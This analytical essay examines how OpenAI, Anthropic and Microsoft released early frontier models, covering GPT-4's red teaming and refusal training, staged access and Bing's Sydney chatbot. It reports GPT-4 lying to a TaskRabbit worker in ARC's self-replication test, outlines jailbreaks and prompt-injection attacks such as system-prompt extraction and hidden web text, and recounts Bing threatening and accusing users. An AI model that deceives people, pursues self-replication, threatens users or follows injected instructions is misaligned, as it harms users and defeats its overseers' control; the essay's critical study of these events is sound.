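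What happened next is disputed. Toner later said in an interview that Altman began lying to other directors to push her off the board (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* cites a source of *The New Yorker* who said that directors compared notes and found he had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal. Altman reportedly accepted that he had been "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone. The board dismissed him on 17 November 2023. He returned within five days, after pressure from staff and Microsoft, and Toner left the board.

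Toner told her interviewer that the directors had already been seriously discussing whether to dismiss Altman, after years in which he had withheld information from them, so the disagreement about Claude's release does not by itself explain the conflict. As one example, she said the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". OpenAI's managers may have thought a new interface to an existing model was too minor for the board. But the directors, who had formal authority over the company's mission, had no chance to ask how competitors might react to its most influential launch.

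### Whether Claude hastened ChatGPT

A participant in an online forum on AI safety estimated about a 30% chance that OpenAI employees had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude, been impressed, and developed ChatGPT partly in response. If true, this would weaken the praise for Anthropic, but the comment named no witness or document. *The Atlantic* reported in November 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had circulated inside OpenAI before ChatGPT's launch, which makes competitive pressure plausible but does not show that anyone there had seen Claude.

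In reply, another participant ranked a developer's options by how much they speed up the field. From least to most, these were building nothing, keeping a model completely secret, letting competitors hear of it, demonstrating it publicly, and releasing it to customers. Anthropic may have let word of its model slip out, but OpenAI chose a public launch. A third participant accepted the ranking but would not praise a company just for avoiding the worst options. If the conjecture is right, withholding a model has little effect on a race unless the developer can also keep its existence and abilities secret, which is hard in an industry where employees of different companies know each other.

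### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind?

Many people who followed Anthropic believed that it had a policy of never releasing the most capable model available. In *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, another forum discussion, a commenter recalled an employee explaining that Anthropic wanted to be near the front so that its research was relevant, but "not at the actual front of the pack", to avoid accelerating the race. The commenter could not reconcile this with the release of Claude, which seemed better than anything public at the time. One possible answer was that other companies had better models in private.

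The evidence for a firmer promise is second-hand. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, came away from talking to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, believing that the company had committed not to advance the frontier. Gwern recalled getting the same impression from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022. As he understood it, Anthropic would build the strongest models it could for research, sell only the second best, and wait for someone else to go first. He thought the first two versions of Claude fitted that policy. Amodei's public remarks were softer. He said in one podcast interview that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" and in another that Anthropic had not caused the acceleration of late 2022.

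Some Anthropic employees have said that there was never an explicit commitment, only a priority the company had at the time. One who had looked into its strategy before joining understood it as thinking carefully about each release. The written record supports them. *Core views on AI safety* expresses a wish not to speed up progress, but the future commitment it announces is to develop models beyond certain levels of ability only if they meet safety standards. Anthropic adopted such a policy in September 2023, and the policy does not rule out having the best model in the world.

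In a leaked 2023 pitch to investors, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up, which casts doubt on the softer statements. Gwern argued that this did not strictly contradict what he had heard, since a company could lead in private while selling weaker models. Others doubted that anyone would invest billions of dollars on those terms. Amodei probably said something close to what Moskovitz and Gwern remembered, since their accounts are so similar, but the accounts cannot establish whether he presented it as a promise or a plan. Either way, Anthropic did not correct an impression that helped it with investors and recruits who worried about a race.

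The question became pressing in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that the largest version, Opus, beat its competitors on most common tests. Critics took this as the end of the supposed policy. Defenders replied that Opus was only slightly better than the original GPT-4, which was by then a year old, and scored below a newer version of GPT-4 on some tests.

That defence became harder to make with later models. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, after the UK's AI Safety Institute had tested a nearly finished version. A contributor to the forum discussion *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* suspected that the institute had been given too little access to draw out dangerous abilities that users might find later. In September 2025 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it called its best coding model to date, according to CSET's newsletter. *The Deferral Trap* recounts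 that Anthropic held back a leading model again in April 2026, when it kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public. This time its stated concern was that people would use the model to attack computer systems, not that a release would speed up its competitors. That June it released a related model, Claude Fable 5, with stronger safeguards, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

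## GPT-4: seven months of testing, then access in steps

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, more than three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT with an older model. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, called the release the latest salvo in a fast-moving competition. In the seven months between training and release, outside experts tested the model by attacking it, OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests, and a group of forecasters predicted how its release would affect competitors. OpenAI then gave more people access and added functions over more than a year. Microsoft was an exception to this gradual rollout because its Bing search engine had been running on GPT-4 since February.

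The main record of those months is OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. By "finished training" OpenAI almost certainly meant pre-training, because it kept fine-tuning the model afterwards. Copies of the card differ on how long the safety work took. One gives six months, but readers at launch quoted a copy that gave eight. The six-month copy also mentions DALL-E 3, an image generator released later in 2023, so OpenAI must have edited it after the launch. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) gives "more than 6 months". Early August to 14 March is a little over seven months, and OpenAI began some tests even earlier, on partly trained versions, so GPT-4 is only a rough yardstick for how long testing should take.

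### What OpenAI could predict

OpenAI knew before training ended roughly how good GPT-4 would be on average. Its method was to train much smaller models in the same way and fit a curve to their results:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computing used in training, and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word. The constant c is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes, and the values of a, b and c come from the small models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its computing. Using models trained with up to a thousandth, it also predicted GPT-4's success rate on most of a set of programming problems, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

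Other abilities did not follow a predictable curve. On a test called hindsight neglect, which asks whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A developer who can forecast a model's loss therefore still has to test the finished model to find out whether it will plan an attack or draft a convincing phishing email.

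OpenAI published these forecasts but withheld the model's size, hardware, training data, training method and amount of computing, citing both competition and safety. It had described GPT-2 while withholding the weights, but it sold access to GPT-4 without releasing either the weights or these details. Withholding the details made GPT-4 harder to copy, which was consistent with both worrying about a race and wanting to win it.

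### What the outside experts found

OpenAI began recruiting red teamers in August 2022. More than 50 experts eventually took part, from fields such as chemistry, nuclear and biological risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law and healthcare. OpenAI guessed which areas were most dangerous, had the experts probe them, added safeguards in response and repeated the process.

The weapons experts researched the same questions with GPT-4 and with ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, sometimes by several hours, without loss of accuracy. It was most useful for finding public but obscure information and explaining it to someone with no scientific training. It also made errors that could derail a project, especially in long answers, and the experts could not get it to design new biochemical substances. OpenAI concluded that the model alone was not enough to build such a weapon, which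 also requires hard-to-obtain materials and equipment. The experts did not estimate how likely anyone was to try.

Security specialists found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in a program if the code was short enough to fit in its context window, but it was poor at turning a flaw into a working attack. It wrote realistic phishing emails when given background on the target.

In another test, a red teamer connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a chemical database, a synthesis planner and a supplier's catalogue, and used it to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. When the tester ordered a compound, the supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the parcel arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI could not establish why. The original drug was harmless, but OpenAI noted that the same steps could be used to find alternatives to dangerous compounds. Testing GPT-4 without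 these tools would not have revealed this risk.

OpenAI acknowledged a bias in its choice of testers. Most had university or industry backgrounds and ties to English-speaking Western countries, and the company thought this probably favoured risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind. That is a weakness in a search for unforeseen faults. The testers also worked with earlier versions of the model rather than the one released to the public. OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests of the launch version on 10 March, four days before release.

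### Training the model to refuse

The GPT-4 system card compares an early version of the model with the launch version. The early version could follow instructions but had minimal safeguards. OpenAI fine-tuned the launch version further to make it helpful and harmless. When a tester requested a Twitter biography for a white nationalist, the early version wrote three and the launch version declined. OpenAI picked such examples by hand, so they illustrate the change but can't show how large it was.

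The basic method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid workers wrote good answers for the model to imitate and then ranked several of its answers to the same request. OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings, and adjusted GPT-4 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The company could teach GPT-4 to refuse certain requests by telling the workers to favour refusals for them.

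After RLHF, the model still misbehaved where the instructions to the workers were vague, and elsewhere it refused innocent requests or hedged too much. OpenAI therefore added rule-based reward models. A copy of GPT-4 received an answer and a written set of rules, usually with the user's request, and classified the answer as a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal, forbidden content, or a safe reply. The model in training earned a reward for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing safe ones. OpenAI also used its models to rewrite forbidden requests into very similar acceptable ones, to teach GPT-4 the boundary between them.

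ChatGPT users helped OpenAI reduce GPT-4's hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact. OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as untrue and trained GPT-4's reward model on them. It used a separate method for details that the model invents when it is supposed to rely on a given text. GPT-4 listed the invented details in its own answer, rewrote the answer without them and checked again, up to five times, and OpenAI trained on the before-and-after pairs. The ChatGPT feedback is the clearest benefit of iterative deployment in this case, because public use of a weaker model helped OpenAI improve GPT-4 while still withholding it.

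OpenAI also added safeguards outside the model. It built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to detect content that broke its rules, and had human reviewers check the classifiers' decisions. It could warn, suspend or ban users who kept breaking the rules. OpenAI sped up this work by using GPT-4 to label examples and find gaps in the written policies.

| Measure | Launch version of GPT-4 | Comparison |
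|---|---|---|
| Answers to requests for forbidden content | 82% less likely | GPT-3.5 |
| Handling of sensitive requests, such as medical advice, in line with policy | 29% more often | GPT-3.5 |
| Toxic text on a standard set of prompts | 0.73% | GPT-3.5: 6.48% |
| Avoiding false statements about the world | 19 percentage points higher | Latest GPT-3.5 |
| Avoiding inventions when working from a given text | 29 percentage points higher | Latest GPT-3.5 |
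| Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built on common misconceptions | About 60% | An earlier version: about 30% |

Most of these figures compare GPT-4 with a weaker model, so they mix the effect of the safety work with the effect of a better network. TruthfulQA comes closest to separating the two. OpenAI reported in its launch post that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this test before RLHF and far better afterwards. The 82% figure is a relative reduction, so if GPT-3.5 had given forbidden answers to 50 out of 100 hostile requests, GPT-4 would still have given them to nine.

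In its launch post, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 40% higher than GPT-3.5 on its internal adversarial tests of factual accuracy. Three weeks later, OpenAI told the public that GPT-4 was 40% more likely to produce factual content, a broader claim that sounds like it describes everyday use.

Before this training, the model's confidence in an answer generally matched its chance of being right, but the training weakened that match as a side effect. OpenAI also warned that hallucinations can become more dangerous as a model gets more accurate, because people who have found it reliable stop checking its answers.

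When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it knew several ways to get around the model's safeguards. In one, the user told the model to answer every question twice, the second time as a character who did the opposite of what the rules required. A more effective attack used the system message, the instruction a developer writes to set the model's role. OpenAI told developers about this weakness on launch day. Shane Jones, a software engineer at another company, later found that GPT-4 sometimes produced images for requests in Morse code that it refused in English.

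### Could GPT-4 copy itself?

OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC) early access to GPT-4. ARC, a non-profit that works on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, tested whether the model could replicate autonomously, meaning acquire money and computing power and set up new copies of itself without human help. A system that could do this might keep running after its developer tried to shut it down.

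A language model only produces text, so ARC put GPT-4 in a simple program that repeatedly carried out the commands GPT-4 wrote and fed back the results. This let the model run code, reason in writing before it acted, and delegate tasks to copies of itself. ARC investigated whether such a program, on a rented server with a little money and an account with a language model API, could earn more money, copy itself and make itself harder to stop.

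The component tasks included running a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, making sensible plans, hiding traces of activity, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. ARC found that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating themselves, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of doing so.

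The best-known part of the testing is an exchange with a TaskRabbit worker. GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it was a person with a vision impairment.

The transcript in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows how much help GPT-4 had. The opening instructions told GPT-4 to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service, and gave it a TaskRabbit login, a debit card and the fake name Mary Brown. A researcher browsed, clicked and typed as GPT-4 directed, and described each page to it. When a CAPTCHA blocked the login, GPT-4 proposed handing the puzzle to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced that step with a hint to ask the TaskRabbit worker. The worker solved one puzzle, but the site set another, and the second solution had probably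 expired by the time GPT-4 submitted it, because relaying it through humans was slow. The researcher ended the run there.

ARC allowed this help because it wanted to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models. The episode is weak evidence that GPT-4 could act alone, though the short version in the system card makes it too easy to conclude that it could. It is better evidence about deception, because GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot, and then wrote the excuse, with no hint from the researcher at that point. The fake name may still have made it more likely to pose as a person.

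ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had the version that OpenAI launched, which could take in more text and was sometimes better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to fine-tune and test the launch version to reliably judge the abilities ARC was testing for, but it released the model without waiting for those tests.

Later tests supported the original result within limits. *ARC Evals new report*, a summary of the group's work on versions of GPT-4 and Claude, concluded that casual users were very unlikely to get the models close to autonomous replication without fine-tuning. But better prompts and supporting software made the systems significantly more capable, and fine-tuning by a developer could do the same even when it was unrelated to replication. A reassuring result can therefore become outdated when the developer updates the model or lets customers fine-tune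 it.

### The forecasters' advice

OpenAI also tried to predict how the launch would affect other companies. One reason it gave for its months of safety work was acceleration risk, the danger that a race between AI developers lowers safety standards, spreads bad norms and brings powerful AI sooner. It recruited forecasters with good records in competitions to predict how changes to the launch's timing, publicity and method of sale would affect concrete indicators of acceleration.

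The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including delaying GPT-4 by another six months and publicizing it more quietly than GPT-3. A separate evaluation suggested that GPT-4 would affect other countries mainly by increasing demand for competing products there. OpenAI did not publish the indicators or the size of the predicted effects, so it is unclear how much six more months would have slowed the race.

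OpenAI responded on publicity, saying it had learned from recent launches that keeping quiet achieves little when the public can easily try a striking new ability. That fits what happened with ChatGPT. It launched GPT-4 in March without explaining why it had not delayed the release.

OpenAI had plausible reasons not to wait until September. It called its forecasting "still experimental" and may not have trusted the result. It may also have thought that seven months of testing had already achieved most of the benefit. Competition is another likely reason, since Claude and Bard both opened to outsiders that month and OpenAI could have lost customers by waiting. Competitors had also begun to respond to GPT-4's use in Bing, though OpenAI had agreed to that use.

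It is also unclear whether concern about acceleration delayed the launch. Red teaming and refusal training take months whatever a company thinks about racing. If OpenAI needed the whole period for that work, its concern about competitors did not lengthen the delay. To show that it did, OpenAI would have had to say when the model was otherwise ready. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, typically when that project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. That promise applies only near the end of a race to AGI, and GPT-4 was far from that point.

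In April 2023 OpenAI accepted that future systems might need more than six months before release. It argued that policymakers and AI providers would therefore have to ensure that AI was governed effectively worldwide, "so no one cuts corners to get ahead". This describes the problem fairly, but OpenAI could have held GPT-4 back for longer without waiting for such governance.

### How access widened

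| Date | Who gained access, or to what |
|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | Text for ChatGPT Plus subscribers, with a cap on messages; API by waitlist; image input for one partner |
| 23 March 2023 | Plugins, for a small group from a waitlist |
| 6 July 2023 | API for all existing paying customers |
| 19 July 2023 | Message cap for Plus subscribers rises from 25 to 50 every three hours |
| 25 September 2023 | Image input made broadly available |
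| November 2023 | Fine-tuning of GPT-4, in an experimental programme |
| May 2024 | Limited use for people without a subscription, through the successor model GPT-4o |

Several of these steps had more to do with computing power than with safety. OpenAI expected to be "severely capacity constrained" at launch and said it would admit API developers gradually "to balance capacity with demand". OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* reports that millions of developers asked for access after March. According to ITPro's *GPT-4 API is now generally available to paying customers* (2023), the company opened the API to existing paying customers on 6 July and planned to admit new developers by the end of that month. It said it would then raise limits as computing power allowed.

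The message caps had the same cause. A reply on OpenAI's behalf in the forum thread *You've reached the current usage cap for GPT-4* attributed them mainly to a shortage of computing power. Search Engine Journal (2023) reported the increase to 50 messages in July, when some subscribers were already sending far more and others still had the old limit. A slow rollout gives a developer time to notice problems whatever the reason for it, but a company that widens access as fast as its computers allow is not setting the pace on safety grounds.

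GPT-4's functions are the stronger reason to call its release staged. OpenAI had left image input and customer fine-tuning out of the March system card. It first gave image input to Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for blind and partially sighted people. OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* (2023) describes a pilot with nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers from March to early August, meant to improve safety and ease of use, and a test group that had grown to 16,000 by September. OpenAI announced the wide release on the page for its *GPT‑4V(ision) system card* (2023), so image input had its own trial and published assessment before most people could use it.

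OpenAI began offering plugins much sooner, nine days after GPT-4's launch. They let ChatGPT search the web, run programs and use services such as Expedia and Instacart. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) reported that red teamers had found ways for unprotected plugins to send fraudulent emails, get round safety rules and misuse the information they received. The red teamers had also used prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in outside text take over the model. OpenAI gave these findings as a reason to start with few users. It also let the browser fetch pages but not submit forms, and ran programs without internet access. These limits were sensible, but OpenAI could not have learned much about GPT-4 from nine days of public use.

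OpenAI said in July that it was working on a safe way to offer fine-tuning and expected to do so that year. In November it offered GPT-4 fine-tuning, but only to selected customers. Free use took longest. At launch OpenAI had only hoped to offer some free queries. Subscription income and scarce computing explain the wait better than safety does, since anyone could use GPT-4 in Bing without paying. In these announcements, OpenAI never named a result that would have stopped the next step.

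### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI set out its reasons for releasing models this way in several texts, beginning with OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which it published in February 2023, a few weeks before GPT-4. Together they amount to an argument with four premises:

1. A developer cannot foresee in a laboratory all the ways in which people will use and abuse a model.
2. People and institutions need time, and first-hand experience, to adapt to more capable AI.
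3. Each model is a small enough step from the last that mistakes will be limited and correctable.
4. The developer can see what goes wrong in public use and act on it before the next step.

If all four hold, a series of releases is safer than keeping models private for years and then releasing a far stronger one, which would give society only "one shot to get it right". OpenAI went further in 2025, writing that if AI develops continuously, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In a 2023 statement to American senators, Aleksander Mądry, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, credited iterative deployment with driving much of the company's understanding (Mądry, 2023, *Statement of Aleksander Mądry*).

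GPT-4 supports the premise about laboratories well. Seven months of testing, with fifty experts involved, did not uncover the Morse code trick, and people kept finding new abilities in the model long after its release. The premise about acting on problems also holds reasonably well when the developer keeps the model's weights.

The claim that GPT-4 was a small step from GPT-3.5 is harder to defend. The step looked modest in everyday use. OpenAI said the two could be hard to tell apart in casual conversation, and when people compared their answers to 5,214 real requests, they preferred GPT-4's 70.2% of the time. But the step looked very large on some difficult tasks. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. Dangerous abilities are more likely to lie among the difficult tasks, and the smooth loss curve does not rule them out.

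### Objections

When a developer learns about a model's faults from public use, someone has to encounter each fault first. The people harmed can include users who act on false medical advice and targets of phishing emails who never chose to use the model. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that everyone affected by AI should have a significant say in how it develops, but it decided by itself when to release GPT-4. In an earlier account, *Language model safety and misuse*, OpenAI admitted that it had been slower to deal with some kinds of misuse where it had no clear policy.

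OpenAI answers that people should learn these lessons while the stakes are fairly low. That is persuasive for faults that are mild and easy to notice, but much less so for overreliance. There the harm comes from errors that users don't see and so can't report, which means a model can be in public use for a long time without its developer learning much about the problem. OpenAI had early evidence that even GPT-4's habit of qualifying its answers might make overreliance worse, by leading people to trust its caution.

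A second objection is that releases also affect competitors. The blogger thezvi, replying to OpenAI's 2025 text, argued that ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off a surge of interest and spending on AI, brought OpenAI money and attention, and helped turn it into a product company. Those effects would have followed whether AI was progressing smoothly or in jumps. If companies get used to launching models as soon as they are ready, each will also find it harder to wait.

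This undercuts the premise that gradual release gives society time. If each launch makes competitors hurry, the next models arrive sooner and society has less time to adapt to them. OpenAI's forecasters expected a later launch to reduce acceleration, so the company had evidence for this objection before it released GPT-4. OpenAI had also conceded that the balance of benefits and harms might shift, for example by "accelerating an unsafe race". It promised to change its plans significantly if that happened, but did not say how it would recognise the shift.

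Because OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights, it could withdraw the model if release proved to be a mistake. thezvi accepts that such a developer can responsibly release more aggressively than one that publishes weights. But withdrawing a model does not take back the information it has already given people or undo the investment its launch has prompted elsewhere. thezvi also expects sudden changes, and counts GPT-4 as a plausible past example. Old safeguards might stop working on a new model just as its failures become much more dangerous. Experience with the previous model would then be a poor guide, and might make the developer overconfident.

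thezvi still supported iterative deployment for the models of the time, on condition that developers also use it to work out when to stop. OpenAI's 2025 text goes some way towards this. OpenAI accepted that the risks of a future model might outweigh its benefits, and said that it might then confine the model to a restricted setting, offer it only to trusted users, or release tools that the model had developed instead of the model itself.

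## GPT-4 inside Bing: faults found by the public

Microsoft gave the public GPT-4 before OpenAI did. The companies had been partners since 2019, and Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. In Microsoft's *Building the New Bing*, Jordi Ribas, a vice president for search, recalled that OpenAI shared its next model with Microsoft in summer 2022, and Microsoft then looked for ways to build it into its search engine, Bing. GeekWire reported that on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI launched GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that people trying the new Bing had been using an "early version" of the model for five weeks. Some users in India had received answers from it in 2022 without knowing.

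### The trial in India

Microsoft began testing a Bing chat feature, code-named Sydney, in India in late 2020, using earlier models. In 2022 it also ran a "small flight", its term for an experiment on a limited number of users, which mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed it in June 2024 after an article by Roose (2024) in *The New York Times*.

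On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained about the chatbot on Microsoft's support forum. Gupta wrote that it "became rude" after a comparison with a robot called Sofia, according to *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023). When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) quotes another reply from the thread: "I do not learn or change from your feedback."

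Gupta had provoked the chatbot to some extent. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* (2023) says that Gupta swore at it and threatened to expose its behaviour. But a search engine with millions of users will have many angry ones. The second complaint involved an ordinary factual question. Futurism describes an exchange dated 5 December in which the chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal still ran Twitter. When the user replied that Elon Musk now owned the company, it accused the user of spreading disinformation.

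A Microsoft representative replied to Gupta's post that she was not sure she understood it and asked whether it concerned Bing. The thread went largely unnoticed until February, when Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping firm Nomic, drew attention to it.

Neither Mollman nor Futurism could verify the transcripts. A hoax is unlikely, though, because the transcripts closely resemble conversations that other people published in February, more than two months after Gupta posted. It is less clear which model wrote the replies. Microsoft said in 2023 that Sydney used "earlier models", and in its later admission it did not identify the users who received GPT-4's answers. If Gupta was talking to an older model, the complaint was a warning about the chatbot that Microsoft was preparing to launch, more than about GPT-4.

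### The February launch

Microsoft (2023) announced the new Bing as a preview on 7 February 2023 and admitted people from a waiting list. The next day Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, used prompt injection to make the chatbot print the hidden instructions that Microsoft placed at the start of each conversation. In them, Microsoft named the chatbot Sydney and told it not to disclose the name. When other users then asked about Sydney and its rules, the chatbot often replied with rants and threats. By 15 February, Willison (2023) had described the chatbot in *Bing* as possibly one of the most "hilariously inappropriate" uses of AI so far.

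Bing's chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him. It accused an Associated Press reporter of committing a murder in the 1990s. In a two-hour conversation with the technology columnist Kevin Roose, it called itself Sydney, said it wanted to escape the search engine, told Roose it loved him and claimed that he was not happily married. *The New York Times* put the story on its front page.

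Bing could only search the web and write text, so it had no means of hacking anyone. The direct harms were distress and false statements about real people. These harms were real but much smaller than those OpenAI's weapons and cybersecurity testers were looking for in the same months.

Most people never saw the chatbot behave this way. After a week of testing in more than 169 countries, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge*, a series of posts about the preview, that 71% of the ratings on Bing's AI-written answers were a thumbs up. It also found that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone".

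On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, counting one question and its reply as a turn. It also cleared the model's record of the conversation at the end of each session and had the chatbot end conversations about its own feelings. Many users complained that the limits made the chatbot useless, and Microsoft soon began to relax them. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported a first increase to six turns per session and 60 per day. By 7 March the limits were eight and 120, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* (2023), and they eventually reached 30 and 300.

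This quick response treated the symptom more than the cause. Some users still brought back the Sydney persona with special prompts, and one built a web page whose invisible text overrode Microsoft's instructions when Bing read it. Dixit (2023) reported in June, in *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, that Microsoft had needed several months of work before people could have long conversations without such outbursts.

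### Why testing missed it

Microsoft had tested the chatbot before launch. In an update for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said it had red-teamed the model extensively with OpenAI, then carried out many rounds on Bing itself. Some testers attacked the system, while others used it as ordinary customers would, to find problems that arise without hostile intent. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that faults like those in their conversation "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

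The fault was easy to miss because long conversations are rare. Microsoft found that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. If testers had held 200 conversations with the usual range of lengths, about two would have been that long, compared with about 10,000 in a million public conversations. Length matters because the model predicts what comes next from the conversation so far. After a long quarrel, most of that text is quarrelsome, so another hostile reply is likely. Microsoft similarly thought that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

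Web search created a problem that ordinary chatbots did not have. Bing added the pages it found to the model's input, so once people had written about Sydney, that input could include descriptions of the model itself. Marvin von Hagen, who had repeated Liu's trick and posted the hidden rules on Twitter, asked Bing a few days later what it thought of him. It searched for his name, found the post and called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". Testing before the launch could not have included such pages, because they did not exist yet.

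The model in Bing was also trained differently from the one OpenAI released in March. Microsoft launched with an earlier version, and accounts conflict on how much safety training it had received. Some outside observers thought it had received little or none of the human-feedback training used for ChatGPT, partly because it repeated itself as untuned models do. According to an account in *The New Yorker*, told largely from Microsoft's side, the model had received such training. Either way, tests of OpenAI's launch version could not show how Bing would behave, and Bing's outbursts are weak evidence about the GPT-4 that OpenAI's customers got.

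Scott's "impossible" is too strong. A tester can hold a 50-message conversation, or automate one, and can plant a web page criticising the chatbot to see how it reacts. These tests may not have looked as obvious in 2022 as they do now, but Microsoft had some reason to expect trouble. In 2016 it took down its Twitter chatbot Tay within 24 hours of launch because Tay was posting racist and sexist messages. Semafor argued that executives could be forgiven for missing a few forum posts but should have known that chatbots go wrong when users provoke them.

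Microsoft's failure to follow up on the forum posts is harder to excuse than the gaps in the laboratory tests, since a limited trial is meant to find such problems. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible for Bing, wrote in February 2023 that nobody had complained in a year of running Sydney in several markets. He then conceded, Semafor reported, that the team's analysis seemed to have overlooked some complaints. Two complaints could not have shown Microsoft how common the fault was, but an engineer could have tried to reproduce Gupta's conversation in an afternoon at most.

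### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review such decisions. According to Microsoft's update for the summit, the companies established the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on levels of ability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a product. Staff from both companies documented for the board how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including results from adversarial testing and outside evaluations where appropriate. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of the finished product. Microsoft said the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

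The board did not review the Indian trial in advance. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, told Roose he had heard that Microsoft tested the model without the board's approval. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, replied that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models and that Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after a predecessor of the board had reviewed and approved it. After the article appeared, Shaw confirmed that the trial had included an early GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand, but said approval came later.

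Kokotajlo also said that the board learned of the trial through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and that it did nothing to stop the wider launch. Shaw's quoted statements do not address this claim. If Kokotajlo is right, people with the authority to act on the complaints failed to do so, which is more serious than Parakhin's team overlooking a forum. But he was passing on what others had told him, and his account does not establish how much detail the board had.

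Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which claimed that OpenAI had advised against the Indian test and that Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance. Tasha McCauley, a director of OpenAI, reportedly heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored". Microsoft's admission supports the claim about clearance, but the claim about OpenAI's advice comes from the magazine's reporting. Madhyamam's summary does not make clear how much Altman knew at the time of the meeting.

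In June 2023, *The Wall Street Journal* had reported a separate warning about the February launch. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* dates the warning to early that year. According to the newspaper, as quoted by HKCERT, OpenAI warned of the dangers of using its technology "without training it more" and suggested that Microsoft move more slowly. If this and Shaw's account are both right, the review process approved a launch that people at OpenAI had advised Microsoft to delay.

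### When a partner controls a stage

OpenAI's seven months of testing applied only to its own version of GPT-4. Microsoft offered the model to some Indian users within five months of the end of initial training, and to people on its waiting list after about six, while OpenAI was still training it to refuse requests. OpenAI could decide when to release GPT-4 in ChatGPT and its API, but once Microsoft had a working copy, OpenAI could only advise Microsoft to slow Bing's release.

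OpenAI was also in a poor position to insist. Dixit notes that Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider and had deepened the partnership, reportedly with an investment of around $10 billion, less than a month before the Bing launch. A safety board that a company shares with its main funder needs a power that does not depend on goodwill, such as control over the version of the model that the partner receives. OpenAI could have supplied a version for internal work and withheld permission for public use until the board approved. Approval after the fact, as in India, cannot protect people who have already taken part in the trial.

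Microsoft's defenders can fairly say that the February preview was a staged release and that it worked. The company started with a waiting list, found a fault and limited it within ten days, before most people had access. That supports OpenAI's argument that some faults appear only in public use. The Indian trial counts against another part of the same argument, that a developer will see what goes wrong and act before moving to the next stage. Users in that smaller trial reported the same kind of behaviour before February, but Microsoft widened access without fixing the problem.

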